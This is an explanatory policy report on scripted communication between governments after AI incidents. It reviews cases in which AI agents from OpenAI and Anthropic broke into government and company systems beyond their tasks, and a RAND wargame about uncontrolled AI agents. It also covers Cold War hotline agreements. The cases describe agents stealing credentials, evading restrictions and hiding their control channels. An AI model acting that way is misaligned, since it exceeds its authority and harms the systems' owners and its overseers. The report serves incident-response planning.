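# Pre-scripted international communication for AI incidents: message templates, data exchange and de-escalation

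## What is pre-scripted crisis communication, and what counts as an AI incident between states?

Pre-scripted crisis communication means writing urgent messages between governments, and settling who may send them and when, before an emergency occurs. Governments have long done this for nuclear and naval accidents. Some researchers and officials now want the same for artificial intelligence, because an AI system built in one country can do damage in another within minutes, and the first country's government may have only hours to explain what happened. An AI incident occurs when an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. It becomes an incident between states when its effects cross a border.

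### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to the US company OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, often on the open internet. The break-in was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

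OpenAI had given the agent the harmless job of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest public timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

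The company told nobody in Australia for another four weeks. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily inbox check. They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made it public at the United Nations General Assembly, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports.

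OpenAI and the Australian government largely agree about what went wrong. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* credited OpenAI with constructive engagement after the first disclosure, but found the disclosure's timing and method inadequate. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

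A notification is a factual message from one state telling another that an incident has happened or may have happened. About 92 days passed between the breach and the day the Prime Minister's office heard of it. For up to 54 of those days, nobody seems to have known about the breach, and no messaging arrangement could have shortened that delay. For the next 29, OpenAI knew but Australia did not, and for the last nine, one Australian agency had the message but the Prime Minister's office did not. A standing notification agreement with a deadline and a named recipient could therefore have helped during 38 of the 92 days, which is less than half but still well worth having.

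The main problem with the email was how it classified the incident. OpenAI's security team explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, reported no evidence that it had reached patient-level records, deleted data or kept a way back in, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But the team presented the incident as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated it as one, spending its first days checking whether the flaw was real. PM&C's reviewers found that the government's procedures were well tested against malicious hacking but not designed to recognise a novel event of this kind, and that uncertainty about its novelty kept the wider policy questions from being raised early. An agreed label such as "unintended action by an AI agent" might have brought the matter to senior officials on the first day.

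On 9 October Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

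### What governments can prepare

Preparation can cover messages, data and restraint.

A precleared template is a message with blanks, whose wording and conditions of use officials have approved before any crisis. The simplest is a holding message, which reports an event and promises more information without stating cause or blame. Had one existed for the Medicare case, OpenAI or the US government could have sent a few lines in mid-August saying that a model under the company's control had entered a specific server on a specific date, that the company did not yet know everything the model had taken, and that a named engineer would call that day. Such a message needs a crisis channel, often called a hotline, which is a standing link between governments for urgent messages by voice, text or data. It also needs a point of contact to receive it, the named office that sends and receives messages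 for its state. Finally, it needs a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that calls for a notification once someone finds that it has been met.

Pre-scripted communication also covers data exchange, because a receiver who gets only a message has to take the sender's word for it. A data-exchange agreement is a standing arrangement on what technical information states will share, with whom, how fast and under what limits on use. OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence" as a courtesy, but nobody had discussed the terms. Under an agreement, both sides would already have known whether that meant server logs, the model's instructions or a full record of its actions.

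Steps of restraint are actions that each side takes or postpones while they establish the facts. The sender might shut the system down and preserve its records, and the receiver might delay public blame or retaliation for an agreed number of hours. These steps aim to avoid inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side misreads an act that was not meant as an attack. Diplomats call such steps, along with notifications and inspections, confidence-building measures, which reduce misreading between rivals without limiting their weapons.

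A notification can be useful without attribution, which is the judgement of who or what caused an event and whether they intended it. Attribution can take weeks and is often contested. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a channel that would carry only technical facts and exclude attribution. The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed on a channel some months later, in September 2026.

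Their definition of an incident is narrower than the one given above. It covers only discrete events that endanger life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response", which excludes slow problems such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy. It also seems to exclude the Medicare breach, which endangered nobody and needed no large-scale response. That boundary is reasonable for an emergency line, since governments come to ignore a line that carries every stray web request. But large incidents are rare, and officials who handle only those will have no practice. Karson and Koh partly address this by asking for regular non-emergency exchanges on the same channel, and small incidents and near misses look like good material for them.

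### Telling a state, a regulator or the public

Three kinds of disclosure are easy to confuse, as happened in the Medicare case. Notification between states, as defined above, goes from one government to another to prevent a misreading and help the receiver protect itself. Reporting to a regulator goes from a company to an authority with power over it. Informing the public goes to everyone at once, including rivals and criminals.

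The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguished three activities in its slides for a US government workshop in May 2026 (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Incident reporting is a formal notice that typically runs one way, from industry to an authority, after the event and within a fixed window. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge in all directions, and incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. None of the three is a message between governments. Karson and Koh chose the word "notification" partly because "reporting" suggests a legal duty, and they want the channel to be voluntary.

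The difference affects timing. The Forum warned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, which is sensible when a regulator may later use a company's report against it. But a foreign government wondering whether it is under attack cannot wait that long. Using two documents meets both needs. A holding message can go out within hours because it contains almost no analysis, and the full report can follow on the regulator's schedule.

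In Australia, the PM&C reviewers recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and ministers plan a regulator that can penalise companies that do not notify the government rapidly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) adds that the reviewers also want options to encourage timely reports of near misses, such as protection for developers who disclose them. These measures would apply to companies and would not commit the US or any other government to tell Australia anything.

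Public disclosure also has drawbacks. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency affected, but in public it left out the organisations' names and some of the detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Once the news was out, the company also could not control how others described the incident. Anthropic used the phrase "unintended model actions" in its own title, while the headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, described attempted break-ins. A foreign ministry that learns of an incident from the press will start with the headline's description of it.

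### Five kinds of cross-border incident

Karson and Koh list the risks they think two rival governments share: malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders. Separating military systems from civilian ones turns this list into five kinds of incident, which differ in practice mainly in who finds out first.

When a military system malfunctions, for example when an AI-guided drone strays across a border or fires on the wrong target, the armed force operating it will probably learn first, from its own instruments. The force on the other side may find out within the same minute because it has been hit, so this type of incident leaves the least time for a message. It is also the only type in which a company is unlikely to be the first to know, although the manufacturer may be the only party able to explain the fault.

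The incidents for which real cases exist are those in which a civilian agent acts beyond its instructions. In the Medicare breach, the developer found out first, by reviewing its own records, but this doesn't always happen. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about that case on 24 July, nobody had yet told the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its own portals five weeks earlier.

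Model theft means copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The thieves can then run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer is most likely to notice the theft, followed by an intelligence service watching the thieves. There may be no victim abroad yet, so a notification would warn of harm that might come, and the company has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Karson and Koh would use their channel for theft by non-state groups, where both governments have something to lose. They would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

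If a criminal or terrorist group misuses a model, who finds out first depends on how the group got access to it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see the accounts and sometimes the requests. If the group has downloaded the model to its own machines, no company can see how the group uses it, and the first sign may be the attack itself. The state where the developer is based may then learn of the incident from the victim and have to answer questions about a system it knows little about.

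Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is hard to regain. That difficulty distinguishes it from the Medicare case, since an agent that exceeds its instructions may still stop when its operator ends the run. The developer, or the company renting out the computers, would probably see the first signs if its monitoring works. Working monitoring can't be assumed, because PM&C's reviewers expect advanced systems to go on behaving in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control". Several states might also find the effects on their networks at about the same time, with no owner coming forward.

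In four of the five kinds of incident, a company will often know before any government does. A state can pass on only what it has heard, so a promise to notify other governments is of little use unless companies have to tell their own government quickly. Karson and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China, but they would start on the channel anyway because setting one up takes time and the risks are growing. That seems right, provided both countries improve their domestic reporting at the same time. Officials will also have to send first messages before they know which kind of incident they are dealing with, since a stolen model, a criminal's tool and a runaway agent can all look like the same intrusion to the victim. A template must therefore allow "not yet known" as an answer.

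### Allies and rivals

The Medicare breach involved two close allies, Australia and the United States, and their relationship shaped what followed. Albanese's government spoke of a "rogue AI agent" and took its complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The damage was political, and the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) listed technology relations with the United States among the matters under closer scrutiny.

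Preparing to communicate with an ally is mostly about speed and detail, because the ally is inclined to believe the message and wants to know what to patch. PM&C's reviewers therefore recommended closer exchange with the leading AI developers, including secondments and technical placements of staff.

Little of that carries over to a rival. Detail that helps an ally can give a rival intelligence. A full account of how an agent broke in shows what the sender's models can do, and a full reply shows where the receiver's defences are weak. Karson and Koh therefore want their US–China channel to be voluntary, to carry only technical incident information, and to give neither side a lopsided advantage. They would also place it in civilian agencies, because they expect military links to suffer first when relations worsen.

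A rival may also doubt the message, or reach its own conclusion before the message arrives. Suppose the agent in the Medicare portal had come from a Chinese company, and Services Australia had found the intrusion on its own in July. Australian officials would have had procedures for malicious hacking at hand, and would probably have settled on their own explanation by the time a Chinese one arrived in September.

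## Why could an AI accident be taken for a deliberate attack?

Investigators who find an intruder in a network normally assume that somebody sent it. If the intruder is an AI agent acting beyond its instructions, that assumption is wrong, but there may be no obvious sign of this in the network. The best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which published its findings five days before OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible.

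### What the victim could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system ran from start to finish. Over a weekend, the agents stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. They worked from many short-lived computing environments and kept switching their control channel between public web services. An intelligence service trying to stay hidden would do much the same. Stolen passwords and disposable machines are useful to any intruder, so an agent that meets a barrier during a hard task can easily end up using a professional's methods. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "computer network exploitation" in its technical report on the case, using a term from US military doctrine for gathering intelligence through networks.

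Within hours, Hugging Face's staff had used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and produce a timeline and a list of the credentials touched. They had also sorted "genuine impact from decoy activity", which implies they already assumed someone was trying to mislead them. But they did not know which model had broken in or who was running it. They considered both a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Both explanations involve a person who wanted to break in, but in this case nobody had intended the break-in.

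A log records which commands ran, in what order and from which address, but not what the operator had asked for. The developer holds the evidence of that, which is in the task instructions, the test set-up and the model's written reasoning. Victims can sometimes guess an intruder's purpose from what it took, but this is unreliable. The Medicare agent, for example, took data that a foreign intelligence service might also have wanted.

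The agent's owner, OpenAI, could not have cleared the matter up immediately either. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the company's side from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On 4 July, agents misusing an internal software server caused an outage. OpenAI's staff revoked the compromised credentials and fixed the flaw, but did not connect their agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. They found out when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so because the intruder had used them.

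If a foreign government had been the victim and had asked Washington that week whether the agent was American, an honest official would have checked with the companies, found nothing and said no. Days later the official would have had to retract that answer, and a suspicious government would have concluded that it had been a lie. A good-faith denial can therefore do more harm than saying that the answer is not yet known.

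### Models, servers and owners in different countries

An address in a log identifies a machine, but the firm that rents out the machine may not know what its customer is doing. An AI agent adds more parties, because one company trained the model, another company or person is running it, and the agent's traffic may pass through public services belonging to several others. These parties can all be in different countries.

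Hugging Face itself used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by American ones. Its staff first tried commercial models for the log analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. If the intruder had been running GLM-5.2, investigators who identified the model would have learned only that someone somewhere had downloaded it, but the press could still defensibly have reported that a Chinese AI had attacked a US company.

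Investigators also have good reason to distrust innocent explanations. The Council on Foreign Relations (2015) warned that hostile cyber operations can involve "various means of deception to thwart attribution", and that delaying precautions made unnecessary military conflict more likely. Evidence that points to a careless AI laboratory might be genuine, or a competent state might have planted it.

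### The outages before the Shenzhen summit

Leaders have to respond to a disaster before the investigation is over, and when facts are scarce, people turn to the suspects they already have. The United States had a mild version of this in November 2026, the week before President Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen.

Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country. On Monday JPMorgan Chase's systems went down for hours, and on Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that carries classified messages. *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026) lists the explanations given: a network capacity upgrade at Microsoft, a router upgrade at the FAA, a software bug at Chase and "routine maintenance" at the NSA. Secretary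 of State Marco Rubio said there was no evidence that hackers, criminals or another state had caused any of the outages.

People still suspected both AI and foreign states. The activist Laura Loomer called the outages a coordinated cyberattack and blamed foreign adversaries without evidence (Skinner, 2026, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, asked for briefings because it was unclear whether "some malignant activity" was involved. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI was behind the failures, citing a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack.

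The data gave little support to the idea of a pattern. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Americans filed nearly 6 million complaints with the outage tracker Downdetector in seven days, the most in any week for a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five, so one bad week in a fairly quiet month was enough to start talk of an attack. Experts told Walker that AI might have contributed indirectly, because AI models find software flaws so quickly that institutions are rushing to patch them, and hurried patching causes failures. If they are right, precautions against an attack can cause outages that people then mistake for one.

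No US official accused China or Russia, so the episode is evidence of public suspicion, not of governments mistaking an accident for an attack. US officials were also well placed to find the cause, because every system that failed was run by Americans and officials could ask the operators what had happened. Even so, former members of Trump's administration said publicly that the government should explain more. If the failures had begun with an AI system in China, Washington would have depended on Beijing for the explanation, in the same week and under the same public pressure.

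### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

From spring 2025, the research organisation RAND ran four two-hour exercises to explore how senior officials might act on such doubts. All four used the same scenario, Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). The players sat as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, including 11 in the last session, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest.

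In the first turn, the players learn that a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players discuss what to recommend to the president without knowing who is behind the attack. The second turn is set a week later, when investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

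In every session, the first turn depended on who was responsible for the attack, and above all on whether China was. If China was responsible, the players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond forcefully enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States should assemble a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A government can hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close technical cooperation.

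A wrong guess about who was responsible would do harm beyond the time lost. If the United States blamed China for a rogue agent's actions, it would alienate the partner it most needed, and its mobilisation would give China a real reason to mobilise too. If it mistook a Chinese attack for the work of a rogue agent, it would share information about its networks with the attacker.

The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that would themselves be disruptive. This is a reason to send messages early, even if they leave the cause open. For example, the message "We have shut the system down" would give a frightened government some idea of what to expect next. In RAND's scenario, however, nobody could have sent that message truthfully, because nobody controlled the agents.

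The players also looked for no-regret measures, meaning steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They named three:

- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command, control and communications
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These measures make sense at home whatever caused the attack, but they may look threatening from abroad. A country that suddenly seals off its military command networks could be protecting them from a rogue AI agent or preparing for war, and a rival relying on satellites and spies won't easily tell which. A short message to other governments explaining the measures would reduce the risk of a misreading.

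The players did not put contact with Beijing on the no-regret list, though their reasoning suggests it belongs there. Under two of their three main explanations, they would have needed to work with China. Under the third, asking Beijing a factual question would have revealed little that the attacker did not already know.

### Telling an accident from an attack

The players wanted the US government to have the ability, which it lacked, to find the origin or owner of an AI agent quickly and to judge whether an attack by such an agent was accidental or intentional. Smith and colleagues treat both tasks as part of a wider capacity to analyze AI models quickly. The players were unsure what form this capacity should take. Most AI expertise is in private companies, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

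Hugging Face's experience suggests that the ability to determine an operator's intent is much harder to build than the ability to identify an agent. Investigators who capture a copy of an agent may work out which model it is, but they will seldom learn what its operator wanted, because that evidence is on the operator's machines. Better analysis by the victim would therefore shorten the list of suspects but often leave intent unclear until the other side supplied records.

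Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that the players wanted. Three cover shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, keeping AI research going under cyberattack and setting rules of engagement for novel threats. The fourth, which came up in two sessions, covers public messaging to American citizens. The fifth covers diplomatic channels. Players in all four sessions said they would need other countries' cooperation and that it would be difficult to arrange in the time available, so they wanted plans for obtaining it quickly. They also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, opened in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. The report shows a demand for prepared communication between states, but it contains no message wording, named sender or trigger for sending a message.

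One session also warned that a rogue agent as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a separate, trusted means of communication. A precleared message is useless if the agent can block it or send a convincing forgery.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

The exercise had only four sessions, and the researchers changed the scenario slightly between them. They drew their findings from analysts' notes on the players' discussions and did not measure how often players chose each option. All the players represented the American side, so the exercise does not show how Beijing would have interpreted the no-regret measures or responded to a call.

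The design also favoured loss of control as an explanation. RAND's team deliberately emphasised it and had invited many of the players because of their work on AI. Players at an exercise about advanced AI probably thought of a rogue agent sooner than a real committee would. A real committee might decide that China was responsible and stop looking for other explanations.

In the second turn, the players were told for certain who was responsible, which real officials may never know. Wargames often simplify in this way. The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a game in which players were told who was behind every attack, and acknowledges that this sacrificed realism. RAND at least kept the culprit unknown for one turn, and that turn produced its most useful result. The finding that the responses exclude one another is also fairly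 robust to the exercise's flaws, because it follows from the options themselves and not from how many players chose each.

### Doubt as a brake

Three wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggest that uncertain officials will not lash out, though RAND's result might suggest otherwise. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding et al., 2025) describes the games, in which senior experts again played cabinet-level officials, this time after a destructive cyberattack linked to a particular state.

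In the Russian game, an attack on the power grid left millions without heat in winter and indirectly caused a few deaths. One security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed activist hackers, and the NSA had not decided. In the Chinese game, an attack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands, some fatally, while China was imposing a quarantine on Taiwan. Attribution was again weak. In the Iranian game, an attack breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, and the intelligence agencies named Iran's Revolutionary Guard with high confidence.

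In the first two games, the players held back because they were unsure who had attacked. One said, "We want to impose costs but not escalate", and added that they were not sure whom to impose them on. Another described the position as "hurry up and wait". Against Iran, they called for military strikes at once. We can't tell from this comparison how much attribution mattered, because the Iranian attack also killed far more people and came from a weaker opponent. Harding and colleagues say they would need more games to separate these factors. Better evidence is that players repeatedly gave uncertainty as their reason for waiting.

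Another reason for restraint, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, is that cyber operations usually destroy less than conventional attacks, which can make them easier to tolerate. Most AI accidents would presumably be even easier to tolerate. An intrusion that copies some files, for example, is unlikely to start a war by itself.

But this restraint is not dependable. Some players in the Russian game wanted to blame Moscow publicly before they had the evidence, and one said they should be willing to "jump the gun". In the Chinese game, players seemed to ask less about who had poisoned the water after the move against Taiwan. If a runaway Chinese AI agent struck an American utility during a Taiwan crisis, officials would likewise have largely stopped asking who was responsible.

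The CSIS players also showed surprisingly little interest in intent. They did not raise it themselves, and when the organisers asked, most said it did not matter. One player in the Chinese game argued that anyone who puts lye into drinking water knows people will die, and that this knowledge amounts to intent. RAND's players, by contrast, wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. The scenarios probably explain the difference, because CSIS gave its players a hostile state with an obvious motive, while RAND named no culprit. If so, a message saying that an incident was an accident will help most if it arrives before the receiver has settled on an enemy, and if few people have died. After thousands of deaths, a government may treat recklessness with a powerful AI system much as it treats malice.

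### When an attack passes for an accident

A deliberate attack could also be mistaken for an accident. A state that has attacked on purpose can claim that it lost control of one of its AI systems. Every genuine accident makes that claim more plausible, and a standing procedure for reporting accidents would give the attacker a respectable way to make it.

Mistaking a deliberate attack for an accident may be the more common error. According to Harding and colleagues, past US governments treated most cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes. They add that states use cyber operations because the confusion keeps opponents off balance. An attack would serve that purpose well if opponents could neither prove nor rule out an accident.

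A government that believes a false excuse can still retaliate a month later, but it cannot take back a strike on a country that had only suffered an accident. This is a strong argument for patience after an isolated incident, but a weaker one when the attack is meant to buy time. In all three CSIS scenarios, the attacker wanted to distract Washington from aggression against a neighbour, and a month's delay would have given it the time it needed. Players in the Russian game worried that waiting too long would fail to deter Moscow from going further.

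A government that receives notice of an accident can reduce the danger by postponing retaliation while it keeps its forces alert, closes the breach and watches for movement elsewhere. RAND's players similarly asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. However, alert forces can alarm a state whose accident was real, much as a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995.

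Even an honest account may not end the doubts. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. Two days later, others were asking for more transparency while the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. This happened even though the victim and the developer were working together and had no military rivalry to overcome.

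## How have earlier agreements scripted warnings between states?

Most agreements that script warnings between states date from the Cold War, and several followed a crisis or an accident. The earliest set up a line over which leaders could send written messages with any content. Later agreements specified when to send a message, and then what it should contain. Eventually, a duty officer could fill in a form and send it without asking for approval.

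### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams to Moscow through Western Union. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which created the first hotline between them.

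Each government had to keep its end of the line working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The memorandum listed no events to report and set no deadline for an answer. In a working paper of December 1962, the United States had argued that specifying every occasion for using the line in advance was neither necessary nor desirable, though governments should generally reserve it for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy.

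The hotline carried typed messages rather than voice. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki linked teleprinters in the two capitals, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. The memorandum does not explain the choice of text, but its annex suggests one advantage: Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government could give the other's exact words to its own translators. On the telephone, an interpreter would have had to translate by ear while both leaders waited, and a mistake or an irritable tone could have made matters worse. Typed messages also gave leaders time to consult their advisers, and left a record.

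The annex also made forgery difficult. Each government prepared the keys for encoding its own messages and handed them on tape to the other side's embassy, so a message that decoded properly had almost certainly come from the other government. This would partly address the RAND players' worry about a rogue AI agent sending false messages, provided the agent could not access the keys.

During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used the hotline to Moscow to prevent the Soviets from misunderstanding its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The Soviets could see the fleet but could not be sure why it was moving, and a short written message can settle that kind of doubt. The hotline was used again during the 1973 war.

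### The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement

The hotline left leaders to decide when a message was due. Eight years later the two governments agreed on some triggers, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. The department's introduction to the text names the fears behind it: a technical malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorised action might start a nuclear war. Under the agreement, each side must tell the other about:

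- an accident, an unauthorised act or any other unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon (immediately)
- unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, or signs of interference with those systems (immediately)
- planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other side's direction (in advance)

The agreement requires notice of accidents and unidentified objects only if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent notices go over the hotline, and less urgent ones can go through embassies. The agreement has no set form of words, but the state that owns the weapon involved must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it.

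The duty to report unidentified objects is unusual because it falls on the government that has seen something it cannot explain, rather than the one that caused it. An AI version would suit the victims of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. A government could report strange activity on its networks and ask what the other side knew, without accusing anyone. Ruhl proposes that the United States and China copy the 1971 agreement for AI incidents. It is hard to judge how well the original has worked, since most crisis messages are classified, as Ruhl concedes.

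### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made mock attacks. The two navies' staffs negotiated a remedy in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The resulting agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises, is mostly a code of conduct. For example, ships must not simulate attacks on each other, and surveillance ships must keep a safe distance.

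The agreement also requires ships manoeuvring near each other to use recognised international signals, and the two navies added special ones of their own. One of these, IR1, meant that a ship was engaged in oceanographic work. A lookout could read it without knowing the other side's language, and a captain needed nobody's permission to send it. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

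The yearly review nearly failed in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy had sent a landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the Americans counted six violations between 11 and 18 April and two more incidents by 26 April. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that a postponement might let Moscow claim a breach and demand new negotiations. The Americans went, but declined the lavish excursions that had been part of earlier visits.

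John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was not a neutral judge, and the eight complaints of April 1980 show that the rules were not always followed. But his account of what each side stopped doing is specific enough to be persuasive.

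The agreement worked without precise definitions. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet side accepted the American view that the agreement should set general rules of conduct rather than fixed distances. Officers could then argue every year about what "safe" had meant in actual cases. AI incidents are also hard to define in advance, so an annual review like this may be the most useful thing to copy from the navies.

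### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed American and Soviet centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Navy secretary. That autumn, the Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches, and a single colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alarm.

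The nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in September 1987 did less than Senators Nunn and Warner had wanted. Their group had also hoped for talks on nuclear doctrine and for contact during nuclear terrorism incidents. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes the centres as a secure channel for notices that other treaties require. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the defence ministry.

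Under a 1988 agreement, a state planning to launch a long-range ballistic missile must give at least 24 hours' notice through the centres, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. An officer enters these facts in a format both sides have already agreed, and staff on the other side immediately translate the notice and pass it to the agencies concerned. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call such notices "in essence preauthorized" because no senior official has to make a phone call. Negotiators and their governments approved the wording when they made the treaty.

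The centres' staff get plenty of practice. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet one in its first year, and the two sides later exchanged more than 25,000 under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting nuclear weapons. As of 2023, operators tested the line every two hours, with a person answering at each end.

The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States put its forces on higher alert. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told Moscow about the new alert level through the centre. He added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." His message is a good model for a government that has to take one of the no-regret measures that RAND's players discussed, such as sealing off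 its military networks. Armitage reported a step that Russia could probably observe for itself, ruled out the most dangerous explanation and left the details for later.

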